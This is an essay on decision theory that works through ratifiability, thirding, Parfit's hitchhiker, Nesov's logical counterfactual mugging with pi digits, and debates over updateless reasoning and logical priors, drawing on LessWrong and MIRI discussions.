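In the proof's example, someone gives the agent a bottle of wine. The predictor poisoned it the day before if the agent's policy gave any positive probability to drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. An agent that drinks with probability *p* > 0 expects −100*p*, while one that never drinks gets 0, so never drinking is the only optimal policy.

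But if the agent is certain that it never drinks, it can conclude that the wine is good, and a causal reasoner prefers to drink good wine. Giving some credence to being the predictor's forecast instead of the real agent, as in the simulation argument, doesn't change this preference. The forecast's choice can affect whether the predictor poisons the wine, but that makes no difference if the real agent never drinks it. Only the possibility of being the real agent affects the calculation, and it favours drinking.

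Cooper and colleagues' theorem applies to any rule for dividing credence that meets two conditions:

- **Faithful.** If the problem contains an exact counterpart of the agent, which follows the same policy and has a positive probability of existing, the agent gives some credence to being that counterpart. It also believes that choosing an act makes the counterpart more likely to do that act than choosing any other would.
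- **Not fanciful.** The agent never gives credence to being in a state that has zero probability under its policy.

The real agent counts as an exact counterpart of itself, so faithfulness requires it to give some credence to being the person holding the glass. The second condition requires it to give no credence to the wine being poisoned. When both conditions hold, the causal gain from drinking is positive, so a policy of never drinking isn't ratifiable. Thirding meets both conditions.

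Neither condition is easy to give up. An unfaithful agent would have to be certain that it isn't the one holding the glass, or think that deciding to drink wouldn't make it more likely to drink. A fanciful agent could refuse the wine if it thought a person holding the glass had at least a 1 in 101 chance of holding poison, but it would have to believe this while being certain of a policy under which the wine is never poisoned.

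Cooper and colleagues also show that any rule that always ratifies the best policy would give the agent no guidance in some problems. In their example, there are two choices, each made by a counterpart who follows the agent's policy with the probability rounded down, say to the nearest hundredth. All policies that round to the same figure are equally good, and each is best for a whole range of payoffs. The agent's credences are not allowed to depend on the payoffs, so the rule can ratify all these policies across the range only if the agent believes that its act has no effect. Every policy that randomises is then ratifiable, including ones that do badly.

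A jump in the forecast doesn't always cause trouble. In ordinary Newcomb, Nozick's rule against randomising makes the forecast jump when the probability of taking one box reaches exactly 1. An agent who is certain to take one box, and who gives a credence of 1/2 to being a forecast that determines what is in the box, still expects to gain $499,500 by taking one box rather than both. The forecast matters in this case even though the real agent sticks to its policy, whereas in the wine problem it matters only if the real agent does what it is certain it won't do.

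A predictor who runs a finite number of independent copies can't produce the jump. Suppose it runs one copy and poisons the wine if the copy drinks. A policy of drinking with probability *p* is worth *p* − 101*p*². The best policy is to drink with probability 1/202, and a causal reasoner who uses thirding finds it ratifiable. If the predictor runs a thousand copies and poisons the wine if any of them drinks, the best policy is to drink about once in 200,000 times, which is also ratifiable. However many copies the predictor runs, probably none of them will drink if the chance of drinking is small enough. The predictor can punish every positive chance of drinking only if it learns the policy itself, which it can't do just by watching copies choose.

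## Does the rescued hitchhiker pay if the driver only read his face?

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker usually predicts what the hitchhiker will do without simulating him. In Parfit's own version, the driver can tell that the hitchhiker is a poor liar. In Yudkowsky's, the driver is Paul Ekman, who reads facial expressions. A hitchhiker standing at the cash machine then seems to have no reason to wonder whether he is a simulation. The case is easier to judge if we first suppose that the driver does simulate him.

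### A driver who runs a copy

Suppose the driver scans the hitchhiker by the roadside, runs a copy who believes he has reached town, and rescues the real hitchhiker only if the copy pays. Let *L* be the value of rescue, *C* the fare and *p* the probability that the hitchhiker's policy pays in town. The policy is worth:

*p*(*L* − *pC*)

This is the transparent Newcomb formula without its constant, so the earlier results still apply. The causal gain from paying is (*L* − 2*pC*) / (1 + *p*). If a life is worth $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000, the gain is $499,000 for a hitchhiker who is certain to pay and $1,000,000 for one who is certain to refuse. Always paying is therefore the only ratifiable policy.

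As before, randomising helps when the sacrifice is more than half the prize. At a fare of $800,000, the best policy is to pay with probability 0.625, which is worth $312,500, while always paying is worth $200,000.

A town is much harder to simulate than a room with two boxes. Neal requires the room where the participant deliberates to be isolated, so that the predictor can know everything that might affect the participant's thoughts. The driver would have to foresee the weather, the traffic and the people the hitchhiker meets, or invent a town convincing enough to fool him.

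### A driver who runs nothing

The LessWrong post *my take on a decision theory* proposes that a causal reasoner called Alice should give a credence of one half to being a simulation whenever someone predicts her. A commenter objected that the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker does nothing like a full simulation. The driver only understands his passenger well enough to guess whether she will pay him, so the commenter asked why she should think she is as likely to be his model of her as the real passenger.

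Someone replied that even proving theorems about a person's behaviour is a kind of simulation. The commenter then described a predictor that proves people with certain features nearly always make the same choice, without learning what that choice is. The predictor then simulates someone else with those features and uses the result to predict Alice's choice. The prediction is accurate and relies on a simulation, but Alice knows that the simulated person isn't her. A driver who remembers how an earlier passenger with the same manner behaved is in much the same position, except that the earlier passenger was real.

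Neal holds that such forecasts give a causal reasoner no reason to one-box. When a predictor relies on someone's background or character, the forecast matches the choice because they share causes, which choosing differently would not change. He quotes the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1992 that someone facing "an excellent judge of human character" does better by taking both boxes. He would treat a non-conscious simulation the same way, though he doesn't argue for this. On that view, it makes no difference how vividly the driver pictures his passenger at the cash machine. A causal hitchhiker who is sure that nobody ran a conscious copy of him refuses to pay, because he expects only to lose $1,000 by paying.

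While the hitchhiker is still in the desert, it matters whether the driver reads his face or checks his past conduct. If a sincere resolution to pay would show in his face, making it now could cause the rescue, so a causal reasoner would make it if he could. If the driver goes by how the hitchhiker treated people last year, a new resolution comes too late. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about a predictor who relies on DNA, since no commitment after birth can affect that forecast. They therefore judge a policy by what following it would indicate about the forecast, whether or not adopting it would cause the forecast. By that standard, paying is the better policy with either driver, provided the hitchhiker's policy is good evidence of what the driver will conclude.

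### A fixed suspicion

The hitchhiker might still suspect that the driver somehow ran a copy. Let *s* be his credence in being that copy, and suppose he keeps it fixed whatever he expects himself to do. If he expects to pay, his causal gain from paying is:

*s*(*L* − *C*) − (1 − *s*)*C* = *sL* − *C*

Paying is therefore best when *s* is above *C*/*L*, which is 0.1% at the standard payoffs. For a hitchhiker who expects to refuse, the threshold is *C*/(*L* + *C*), which is almost the same.

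He will pay at most *sL*, his credence *s* times the value *L* of his life. If his credence is 1% and his life is worth $1,000,000, that limit is $10,000. If the fare is $50,000, he expects to lose $40,000 by paying, so he refuses. A driver who reads him correctly leaves him in the desert, and he misses out on the $950,000 that an updateless reasoner would gain by paying.

A fixed credence can also make him pay too readily. Suppose the driver can barely read faces, and rescues 51% of people who would pay and 50% of those who wouldn't. At a fare of $50,000, always paying is worth $484,500 and always refusing is worth $500,000. A hitchhiker with a 10% credence in being a copy whose choice determines whether he is rescued expects to gain $50,000 by paying. He adopts the worse policy because his credence is unrelated to how much the forecast depends on him.

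It is also unclear why the hitchhiker's credence in being a copy should stay fixed. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the driver runs a copy. Otherwise he reads faces, rescuing 99% of people who are certain to pay and 1% of those who are certain to refuse, and the chance of rescue rises steadily with the probability of paying. By thirding, a hitchhiker who is certain to pay has a credence of about 0.01% in being a copy and expects to lose about $899 by paying. A hitchhiker who is certain to refuse should be surprised to find himself in town, because the driver rarely misreads anyone. His credence in being a copy is about 1%, and he expects to gain about $8,900 by paying.

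Neither always paying nor never paying is ratifiable. The hitchhiker settles on paying about 9% of the time, and the driver rescues him about 10% of the time. That policy is worth about $100,000, whereas always paying is worth about $989,000. The theorem linking thirding to the updateless policy doesn't help, because the driver's forecast almost never comes from a copy of the hitchhiker.

### Hours in town

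Suppose the hitchhiker eats lunch and walks around for a few hours before he reaches the cash machine. If a driver who runs a copy always runs it up to the moment of payment, the copy eats the same lunch, or at least remembers it. The copy and the real hitchhiker are then equally likely to remember those hours, so the hours should not make it less likely that he is a copy, and *s* should stay the same.

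But a driver has little reason to simulate the hitchhiker's lunch. He could start the copy at the cash machine and stop soon after it decides, as Neal expects his predictor to do. Suppose the hitchhiker arrives in town 1% confident that he is a copy, and thinks only one simulation in twenty would include so much idle time. By the time he reaches the machine, his credence in being a copy has fallen to about 0.05%. He would have paid the standard fare on arrival, but now he expects to lose about $495 by paying.

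If the driver simulates a copy of the hitchhiker, waiting to be sure he is real doesn't help him. Suppose the driver stops the simulation at six o'clock and treats the copy as a refuser if it hasn't paid by then. A hitchhiker still in town at seven knows he is real and has no causal reason to pay. But if his policy is to wait until seven, his copy won't have paid by six, and the driver will leave him behind.

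### Identifying with the forecast

Cooper and colleagues propose what they call Generalised Generalised Thirding, in which the hitchhiker gives some credence to being the driver's forecast itself. The weight required depends on how strongly the forecast responds to his policy. He can reason this way even if no copy of him exists and he doesn't suspect that one does.

They use the word "dependant" for any part of the world whose behaviour the agent believes depends on its policy. Here there are two, the forecast and the hitchhiker in town. Each has a dependence function *F*, which gives the probabilities of its acts when the agent follows policy *π*. To describe how a dependant responds, they assign it a weight *ρ*, which can't be negative, and a transformation function *τ*. If the agent shifts its policy a small fraction *ε* of the way towards always doing act *a*, these must satisfy:

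new probabilities ≈ *F*(*π*) + *ε* × *ρ* × [*τ*(*a*) − *F*(*π*)]

The transformation function says what the dependant would do if the agent were that dependant and chose *a*. Its answer can be a set of probabilities, because a forecaster may get the agent's choice wrong. The weight says how fast the dependant's behaviour moves towards *τ*(*a*) as the agent's policy moves towards *a*. Both may vary with the policy the agent expects to follow. The agent's credence in being at decision point *s*, which belongs to some dependant, is then:

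*ρ* × expected visits to *s*, divided by the sum of the same product over all decision points

The formula gives ordinary thirding when every dependant is an exact copy with a weight of 1 and a transformation function that leaves every act unchanged.

A driver might rescue 90% of people who would pay and 10% of people who would refuse. If the chance of rescue rises linearly with *p*, it is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. This driver can be modelled with a weight of 1 and a transformation function under which choosing to pay, as the forecast, gives a 90% chance of rescue and choosing to refuse gives 10%.

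Now suppose the hitchhiker is certain to pay, so *p* = 1. There is always one forecast, and on average there are 0.9 hitchhikers in town. His credence in being the forecast is therefore 1/1.9, or about 53%. As the forecast, he raises the chance of a rescue worth $999,000 by 80 percentage points if he pays. As the hitchhiker in town, he loses $1,000:

1/1.9 × 0.8 × $999,000 − 0.9/1.9 × $1,000 ≈ $420,158

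Paying is ratifiable, and with these payoffs it is also the updateless policy, worth $899,100 compared with $100,000 for always refusing. Cooper and colleagues prove that when the dependence function is differentiable, the updateless policy is always ratifiable for their reasoner, although worse policies can be ratifiable too. The impossibility result still applies to forecasts that jump.

The method corrects both mistakes of the fixed credence. At a fare of $50,000, a hitchhiker who faces the 90% driver and expects to pay gains about $376,000 by paying. Always paying remains his best policy until the fare reaches about $470,600, above which he does best to randomise. With the driver who can barely read faces, he refuses to pay $50,000, because the forecast hardly responds to him and he has little to gain by paying. His hours in town don't matter, since the driver made the forecast at the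 roadside and its weight depends only on how it responds to his policy.

### Are the weights chosen to fit the answer?

The definition allows infinitely many weights, because a larger weight is always possible if the transformation function makes a correspondingly smaller difference. Each choice of weight gives the hitchhiker a different credence. The table shows some of the weights that fit the 90% driver when the hitchhiker is certain to pay. The hitchhiker in town has a weight of 1 in every row.

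| Weight on the forecast | Credence in being the forecast | Chance of rescue if he pays / refuses as the forecast | Causal gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/9 (the smallest allowed) | 49.7% | 90% / 0% | $446,255 |
| 1 | 52.6% | 90% / 10% | $420,158 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 90% / 50% | $275,276 |
| 10 | 91.7% | 90% / 82% | $73,239 |

The weight on the hitchhiker in town can also be larger. If it is 1,000 and the weight on the forecast is 1, his credence in being the forecast falls to about 0.1%. He must then believe that deciding to refuse in town would lower his chance of actually paying by only 0.1 percentage points. Paying is still better by about $886. With suitable weights, he could have almost any credence strictly between 0 and 1 without changing what he does.

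Ordinary credence doesn't behave like this. Someone who asks how likely he is to be in a simulation expects the answer to depend on how many simulations there are. If the driver runs none, no fact about the world makes 53% more accurate than 92%.

A commenter on *my take on a decision theory* made a similar complaint about Alice's credence of one half, calling it "specious" and suspecting that it let her pick whichever option was better overall. But he thought that setting her credence by the number of simulations would be worse. In his example, the small box holds $1,000, and the large one holds a cent if the predictor expects Alice to leave the small one. The predictor runs a trillion simulations to predict her choice. Alice is then almost certain to be a simulation, so she gives up $1,000 for a cent.

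That conclusion comes from crediting every simulation with the whole cent, the same mistake as crediting both copies in the mugging with the whole prize. If the predictor follows one simulation chosen at random, each has only a one in a trillion chance of determining the prediction, and Alice should take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues' weights also prevent this overcounting, because the weight on the forecast multiplied by the difference the hitchhiker's choice makes there is 0.8 in every row of the table. With the weight in town fixed at 1, this product and the payoffs determine whether he pays.

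Cooper and colleagues also don't let the credences depend on the payoffs. The hitchhiker can't raise his credence in being the forecast just because he likes the fare, and one set of weights has to give the right answer at every fare, which no fixed value of *s* could do. But the weights come from the rate at which the forecast changes with the policy, and that rate also helps to determine which policy is best. Cooper and colleagues openly look for beliefs that would justify good policies. A causal reasoner who doubts that the best policy in advance should guide him once he is in town needs some other reason to adopt those beliefs.

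### What acts as the hitchhiker does

Their suggested reason is that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If the agent believes the predictor's forecast will match its act exactly, perhaps it should treat the forecast as an exact copy of itself.

This is easier to accept when the forecast comes from reasoning like the agent's own. But the driver may reach the right answer without weighing the fare or wondering whether he himself is the hitchhiker. He may have noticed that people who look him in the eye tend to pay. Such a forecast matches the hitchhiker's choice but has little in common with his reasoning, and the 90% driver's forecast is sometimes wrong.

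The proposal also seems to cover too much. Neal discusses people with a lesion that causes cancer and makes them likely to adopt a decision rule that recommends smoking, although smoking itself is harmless. He thinks they should smoke if they enjoy it, because abstaining won't remove the lesion. But someone who takes his own policy as evidence about whether he has the lesion could call the lesion a dependant, give some credence to being the lesion, and find a "causal" reason to abstain. Anyone who rejects that reasoning needs to explain why the driver's forecast is different. The difference may be that the driver is trying to work out what the hitchhiker will do and the lesion isn't, but the formal definition doesn't include this condition.

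Cooper and colleagues also use an example to argue that an agent shouldn't limit itself to beings who see exactly what it sees. Two twins who reason alike must each decide whether to testify against the other, and their shoes are different colours. Suppose, borrowing payoffs from another of their examples, that each gets 3 if both stay silent and 2 if both testify, while a twin who testifies alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A twin who can see her red shoes knows she isn't the one in blue, so a causal reasoner testifies. If both do this, they get 2 each, although both would get 3 by staying silent. If she instead gives a credence of one half to being her sister, while still caring about the payoff of the twin in red, and expects both to stay silent, her gain from silence is:

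0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

She now stays silent, but only because she gives a credence of one half to something that a glance at her feet appears to rule out. The hitchhiker's position is at least as strange, since he sees a street and a cash machine, and the driver only guessed what he would do while beside a desert road.

The same difficulty can arise when the driver does run a copy. Suppose the copy always sees the same invented town, and the hitchhiker notices that the real one has a different bus station, so he knows he is real. If he could pay in the invented town and refuse in the real one, an updateless reasoner would do that and get the rescue for free. But if the bus station doesn't affect his decision, he will do the same in both towns, and his choice in the real one is still evidence of what the driver saw. A driver can avoid the problem by drawing the copy's town at random from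 the towns the hitchhiker might reach. The copy and a rescued hitchhiker are then equally likely to see any given bus station, so he can't use it to work out whether he is real.

Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, argues that a predictor may need to model only a simplified decision. He imagines a predictor who can't foresee what someone will draw but easily foresees whether they will take one box. Soares thinks that how a person decides determines whether the predictor has to reproduce the whole person, as Aaronson thought it did. Someone who decides by counting the letters in the name of a summer camp brings much of their past into the choice, while someone who just compares two payoffs uses a small procedure that many people share. Soares claims that this procedure was present when the predictor made its forecast, not that he was, with all his memories.

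The driver may need to know only whether his passenger keeps a promise once there is nothing left to gain by keeping it. If he works this out using the same procedure that the hitchhiker will use at the cash machine, then the procedure runs in both places, and in neither does it take the street or the bus station as input. But a causal reasoner has to be unsure which position he himself is in, and the hitchhiker remembers the ride and can see the town. By Soares's point, he could be unsure only if he identified with the procedure instead of with the person who remembers the ride. Otherwise he can be sure that he was never in the driver's head, and he keeps the $1,000.

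## What if the other branch contradicts what the agent has proved or always known?

In Nesov's ordinary counterfactual mugging, the agent's only evidence about the coin is the predictor's announcement, and a copy of the agent can hear the same announcement in the branch where the coin landed the other way. But an agent may have better evidence, such as a proof that the other outcome is impossible or lifelong knowledge that it didn't happen. A copy in the other branch could share that evidence only if it had a faulty proof or a false history.

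### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov proposed a mathematical version of counterfactual mugging in 2009, soon after the original. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay if the digit were even. An agent that doesn't know the digit may think odd and even equally likely, and a policy of paying then has an expected value of $4,950, as in the coin version.

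In the odd case, a copy that believes the digit is even must have been misled. The predictor has to falsify different things depending on how the agent learned the digit.

| How the agent learned that the digit is even | What the predictor does to a copy if the digit is odd | Which causal reasoners pay |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor said so | Tells it something false | Copy and real agent |
| A calculator displayed it | Falsifies the display | Both, if they think this likely enough |
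| The agent worked it out | Leaves its reasoning alone, so it finds that the digit is odd | Only the copy |
| The agent worked it out | Alters its reasoning | Both, if they think this likely enough |

If the agent has only the predictor's word, it is equally likely to be the real agent or a copy, and it pays for the same reason as before. But it can't justify paying as easily by its average winnings over many games, because the 10,000th digit is 8 and an agent who plays repeatedly with that digit loses $100 every time. The average gain is $4,950 again if the predictor picks the position of the digit at random for each game.

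The choice of digit also matters because, unlike a fair coin toss, it can depend on the predictor's motives, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* points out. A predictor that wanted the agent's money could choose a digit it already knew to be even. An agent should refuse to pay if, before hearing the announcement, it gives the digit less than a 1 in 101 chance of being odd. The commenter suggests tossing a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit counts in the agent's favour.

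Now suppose the agent checks with a calculator. Let *f* be its credence, before it looks, that the predictor would run a copy with a falsified calculator if the digit were odd. Assume that real calculators work and that the predictor runs no other copies. An agent that sees "even" then has a credence of *f* / (1 + *f*) in being a copy:

causal gain from paying = (*f* × $10,000 − $100) / (1 + *f*)

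The agent should pay if *f* is above 1%. Checking with a second calculator changes little, because a predictor that can falsify the first calculator's display can also falsify the second's.

### When the agent works out the digit

An agent with enough time can calculate the digit for itself. If the digit is odd, an exact copy will find that it is odd, although the predictor has told it that the digit is even. If the predictor deceives only copies, the copy then knows that it is a copy. Paying costs it nothing and gets the real agent $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent confirms the announcement, knows that it is real and keeps its $100. Paying only when the digit is odd is worth 0.5 × $10,000, or $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying. The causal reasoner follows this policy with no uncertainty about whether it is the copy, and an updateless reasoner that can let its act depend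 on its calculation chooses the same policy.

The policy works because this predictor rewards a copy that pays, whatever the copy has found out. Nesov's stricter predictor checks what the agent would do after concluding that the digit is even. Nesov imagines the agent as a program with one step that works out whether the digit is odd. When the digit is odd, the predictor replaces the result of that step with "even" and runs the rest unchanged. For example, the 10,001st digit is 5, so an agent that pays only on finding an odd digit would refuse after this change and wouldn't get the $10,000.

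The predictor's question may have no answer if the predictor doesn't alter the copy. Another comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argues that when the digit is odd, nothing determines what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, because correct verification would have shown it to be odd. One could ask what the agent would do if its verification malfunctioned, but the commenter notes that this means doubting one's own mental faculties.

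A reply under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes the other branch differently. Whether the digit were even or odd, people would eventually discover which, so nobody in either branch would be mistaken. But a predictor's computer is bound by the same arithmetic as everything else, so for the false branch it can only simulate someone who has got the answer wrong.

### Doubting one's own calculation

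An agent can consistently give some credence to being such a copy, as long as it treats "my calculation came out even" as possibly misleading evidence, like a calculator's display. The formula for the falsified calculator then applies, with *f* as the agent's credence that the predictor would alter a copy's reasoning if the digit were odd. If the agent is sure that the predictor works as Nesov describes, *f* is 1 and paying gains $4,950.

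This doubt is hard to limit to one calculation. The agent also uses arithmetic to work out that paying is worthwhile, and the predictor could change that calculation too. But hardly any of the agent's other beliefs depend on the 10,000th digit of pi, so the predictor can alter that belief and leave the rest alone. Making a copy believe that 1 is even would be much harder, because the copy would have to overlook the fact that 1 isn't twice a whole number, and probably much else about counting. After so many alterations, the copy's choice might reveal little about what the agent would do.

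An agent that is completely certain of its calculation can't use this argument. It gives the odd case zero probability, and a "not fanciful" rule for credences then forbids it from thinking it might be the altered copy, so it keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, the altered copy is just as certain of its false result, so it also refuses to pay and the real agent gets nothing.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds this general kind of doubt into a theory of learning agents. The theory models whole universes, including the agent, as programs. The agent uses Bayesian inference to estimate which universe it inhabits, including which policy it is itself running. The paper offers this as a substitute for functional decision theory's logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if a fixed algorithm had produced a different output. It argues that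 nobody has yet given such counterfactuals a proper mathematical definition.

In Nesov's problem, this approach could let an agent suspect that its program contains a planted result. It wouldn't give the agent a universe in which pi has a different digit, because every program that calculates pi correctly gets the same digit. The theory is also a form of evidential decision theory, so an agent may pay because paying is a good sign, even without a causal reason.

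### A star that would have turned purple

A false history is easier to simulate than false arithmetic, because the copy can reason perfectly and still be wrong about the past. In *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory* (2010), Benja Fallenstein described a case that involves both. A predictor tells an AI that a million years ago the predictor calculated a distant digit of pi. If the digit was even, the predictor forecast whether the AI would press a button. It destroyed Earth at once if it expected the AI not to press, and turned the star Alpha Centauri purple if it expected the AI to press. If the digit was odd, it built a device that will destroy the solar system if the AI presses the button.

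The AI's builder can see that Earth still exists and that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so the digit must be odd, and an AI that presses the button will kill everyone. But pressing looks better when judged from before the calculation. Wei Dai compared the two policies in a reply. If the AI's policy is to press, there are two equally likely outcomes: the universe continues with a purple star, or Earth lasts another million years. A policy of not pressing is equally likely to lead to immediate destruction or to a universe that continues with an ordinary star. If the colour of the star doesn't matter, pressing is better by half the value of those million years.

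One reader suggested that the AI calculate the digit and press only if it is even. Another pointed out that the predictor could use a mathematical statement without revealing which one, so the AI would have nothing to calculate.

In 2010 Fallenstein argued against building an AI that would press. She later changed her mind, and set out a version that uses a biased coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent chooses whether the predictor creates a friendly AI, which would secure humanity's future, or destroys humanity. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have created the friendly AI if it expected the agent to choose destruction on heads, and destroyed humanity otherwise. In the relevant variant, the predictor tossed the coin a million years ago, and tails would have turned Alpha Centauri purple. Everyone, including the agent, has always known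 that the star isn't purple.

Let humanity's survival be worth 1 and its destruction 0. Judged in advance, choosing destruction on heads is worth 0.999 and choosing survival is worth 0.001.

Suppose that on tails the predictor runs a copy that hears "heads" and remembers an ordinary Alpha Centauri. On average, 0.001 real agents and 0.999 copies have the same evidence, so thirding gives a credence of 999/1000 in being a copy. Halving agrees, because each side of the coin contains one chooser. The copy saves humanity by choosing destruction, while the real agent destroys it:

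causal gain from choosing destruction = 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.998

A lifetime of seeing an ordinary star doesn't reduce this gain, because the copy remembers the same lifetime. Looking at the star again doesn't reduce it either.

The predictor must invent far more here than in the ordinary mugging. The copy needs false memories of the night sky and of every photograph and star chart that shows Alpha Centauri. Different people might also have been born after a million years under a purple star, so the person copied might never have lived in the tails world. A cash prize would then have no obvious recipient. Fallenstein's stakes avoid this problem, but the copy must still care about the survival of a humanity whose history it doesn't know.

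The coin was so likely to land tails that the agent has a causal reason to choose destruction even if it doubts that any predictor would run such a copy. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor would run one on tails, its credence in being a copy is about 91%. It has this causal reason as long as it puts the chance above 1 in 999.

### When nobody runs the copy

Now suppose that the predictor makes its forecast without running a copy. On tails, nobody, real or simulated, then hears "heads" and remembers an ordinary Alpha Centauri. An agent with that evidence can be sure that the coin landed heads:

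causal gain from choosing destruction = 0 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −1

The causal reasoner chooses survival, but the updateless reasoner still chooses destruction, because its calculation depends only on how accurate the forecast is. Suppose that on tails the predictor has a fixed probability of forecasting wrongly and so doing the opposite of what it should. Destruction is then the better policy if the predictor is right more than about 50.05% of the time.

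Some readers of Fallenstein's 2010 post doubted that a predictor could do this without creating someone conscious. To predict what a person will build, the predictor may have to predict what they will think and write about their own experience. Fallenstein replied that a rough calculation could give very good predictions without simulating a brain. A critic answered that such a shortcut can't be perfect for every possible mind, since someone could build a mind that it always gets wrong. That is a good objection to an infallible predictor, but the updateless argument only needs a predictor slightly better than chance.

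Fallenstein's later argument uses what she calls an l-zombie, short for "logical philosophical zombie", which is a mind that a computer could have run but that nothing ever runs. It would think and say that it was conscious if a computer ran it, but it has no experiences because nothing does. Nobody needs to have written the program down, since she treats every possible program as a mathematical object.

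The agent that remembers an ordinary star is a living person if the coin landed heads and an l-zombie if it landed tails. The l-zombie's program would still conclude "I have experiences, so I exist, so the coin landed heads". Fallenstein thinks this mistake is usually harmless, because what an l-zombie would do normally has no effect on the world. But here the predictor acts on a forecast of what the program would choose. If this reasoning leads the program to choose survival, the predictor destroys humanity on tails. She concludes that the decision process can't use its own existence as evidence about the coin, and that it should choose destruction.

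This argument gives a causal reasoner no reason to choose destruction. Thirding counts the agents expected to exist, and the expected number of running copies is zero. If the agent knows that someone is running its program, it knows that it isn't an l-zombie. An l-zombie's choice also isn't an event that could cause the forecast. When the predictor relies on statistics, those statistics and the predictor's own reasoning cause the forecast.

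The agent could give some credence to being an l-zombie anyway. But if it can't use its experiences as evidence that it exists, it has to count all the minds that could exist. In a small universe, almost none of them ever run, so the agent should conclude that it is almost certainly an l-zombie. Fallenstein rejects this conclusion. She uses "I think, therefore I am" to decide what to believe and updateless reasoning to decide what to do. The agent can therefore be sure that the coin landed heads and still choose destruction. She adds that the agent should be deeply sad when it makes this choice, because anyone alive to announce it is living in the branch where humanity dies.

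She also suspects that l-zombies may not exist, because a large enough universe would contain every physically possible mind somewhere. An agent could then reasonably wonder whether it was a distant duplicate. But a duplicate that doesn't influence the forecast gives a causal reasoner no more reason to make the sacrifice than Bill's copy did in the ordinary mugging.

### Should updateless reasoning ignore mathematics as well?

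An updateless reasoner sets aside what it has observed when it chooses a policy, but it is less clear whether it should also set aside what it has proved. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* gives an argument that it should. Someone who gives the millionth digit of pi a 50% chance of being odd, and who expects a counterfactual mugging that depends on it, would want to write a program that pays even after it has seen a proof that the digit is even. To the program, this may look like handing over money because 2 + 2 = 4, but the writer would have wanted to change a program that refuses. The post suggests that the writer might have to give the program a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using no matter what it later proves.

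*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the same conflict between a weak agent and the smarter agent it writes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) The notes propose that the smarter agent should pay in the mugging but still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet on it. On a $100 bet at even odds, an agent that calculates the digit is certain to win $100, while one that guesses gains nothing on average. In Nesov's mugging, refusing because of the calculation means giving up a policy with an expected value of $4,950 under the original probabilities. So the agent needs to do the mathematics and know which results to act on and which to set aside.

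In 2010 Fallenstein accepted only part of this argument. She considered a mugging in which the agent must also pay $1 before the toss. An agent that judges each payment by what it knows at the time pays the $1 but then refuses to pay the $100, so the predictor never gives it the prize. It would do better to commit in advance. But she thought it should commit using everything it already knew, including mathematics. It would then pay if it learned the digit after committing, and refuse if it had known the digit before. By this standard, nobody should make the sacrifice in the Alpha Centauri case, because nobody who knew the star's colour ever had a reason to commit to it.

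DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* rejects the appeal to earlier selves altogether. A person's earlier self may gain if the predictor expects the later self to cooperate, but DiGiovanni sees no independent reason for the later self to measure success from that perspective. In his view, an earlier intention matters only if it determines what the person later does, in which case the person has nothing left to decide. A causal reasoner that has proved the digit is even can use the same argument against adopting the perspective of the weak agent that wrote the reasoner.

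Some objections are specific to mathematics. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argues that an ordinary observation tells an agent where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas a proof can change which worlds the agent thinks are in the collection. The value of every policy may then change, and the commenter's tentative answer is not to pay. Another commenter doubts that the difference is sharp. If a safe contains an ordinary fact and its combination depends on an unsolved mathematical problem, not knowing what is in the safe feels the same as not knowing the solution.

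*Two Types of Updatelessness*, by Abram Demski, notes that paying in a counterfactual mugging benefits only possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. If the mugging depends on a digit of pi, the agent can also argue that those selves were never possible. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* similarly says that paying gets the agent nothing "in the real mathematical universe", and concedes that no satisfactory theory of updateless reasoning about logic exists.

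Such a theory would have to define what happens in a world where a mathematical falsehood is true. In ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything, so "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true when the digit is odd. One proposal under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* is for the predictor to accept whichever statement has the shorter proof. But if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, both statements follow from it almost immediately, and the lengths of their proofs may reveal little about the agent.

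A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* tries to avoid this by using a mathematical coin whose value is too hard for the predictor to prove. The agent then pays, but it can't establish that the value is that hard to prove. For all it knows, the predictor could disprove the unfavourable outcome and would then reward every agent, including those who refuse. The commenter considers it a serious flaw that the agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

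A simpler rule is to ignore observations when choosing a policy but to use everything one can calculate. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it loses only when someone bases a bargain on a mathematical fact. Wei Dai has suggested that such bargains could matter. In one of his examples, an agent that wants only paperclips is in control because of the value of a digit of pi. It can make 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been different, an agent that wants only staples would have been in control and faced the reverse choice. Before either knows the digit, each can expect far more of what it wants if both make what the other wants. But once the paperclip agent has calculated the digit, it knows that the staple agent could never have been in control, so it makes paperclips.

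*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* asks what two parties with different goals should do if they are building an AI together. They could agree now on how much weight each goal gets, although later mathematical discoveries may make those weights look wrong. They could let the AI set the weights once it knows more. Or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) studies which of an agent's properties persist when it can modify itself, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. This is relevant to the dispute because the weak agent in the MIRI notes would not want its successor to refuse the mugger. But showing that an agent would preserve a policy of paying doesn't show that paying is right for an agent that already knows the digit.

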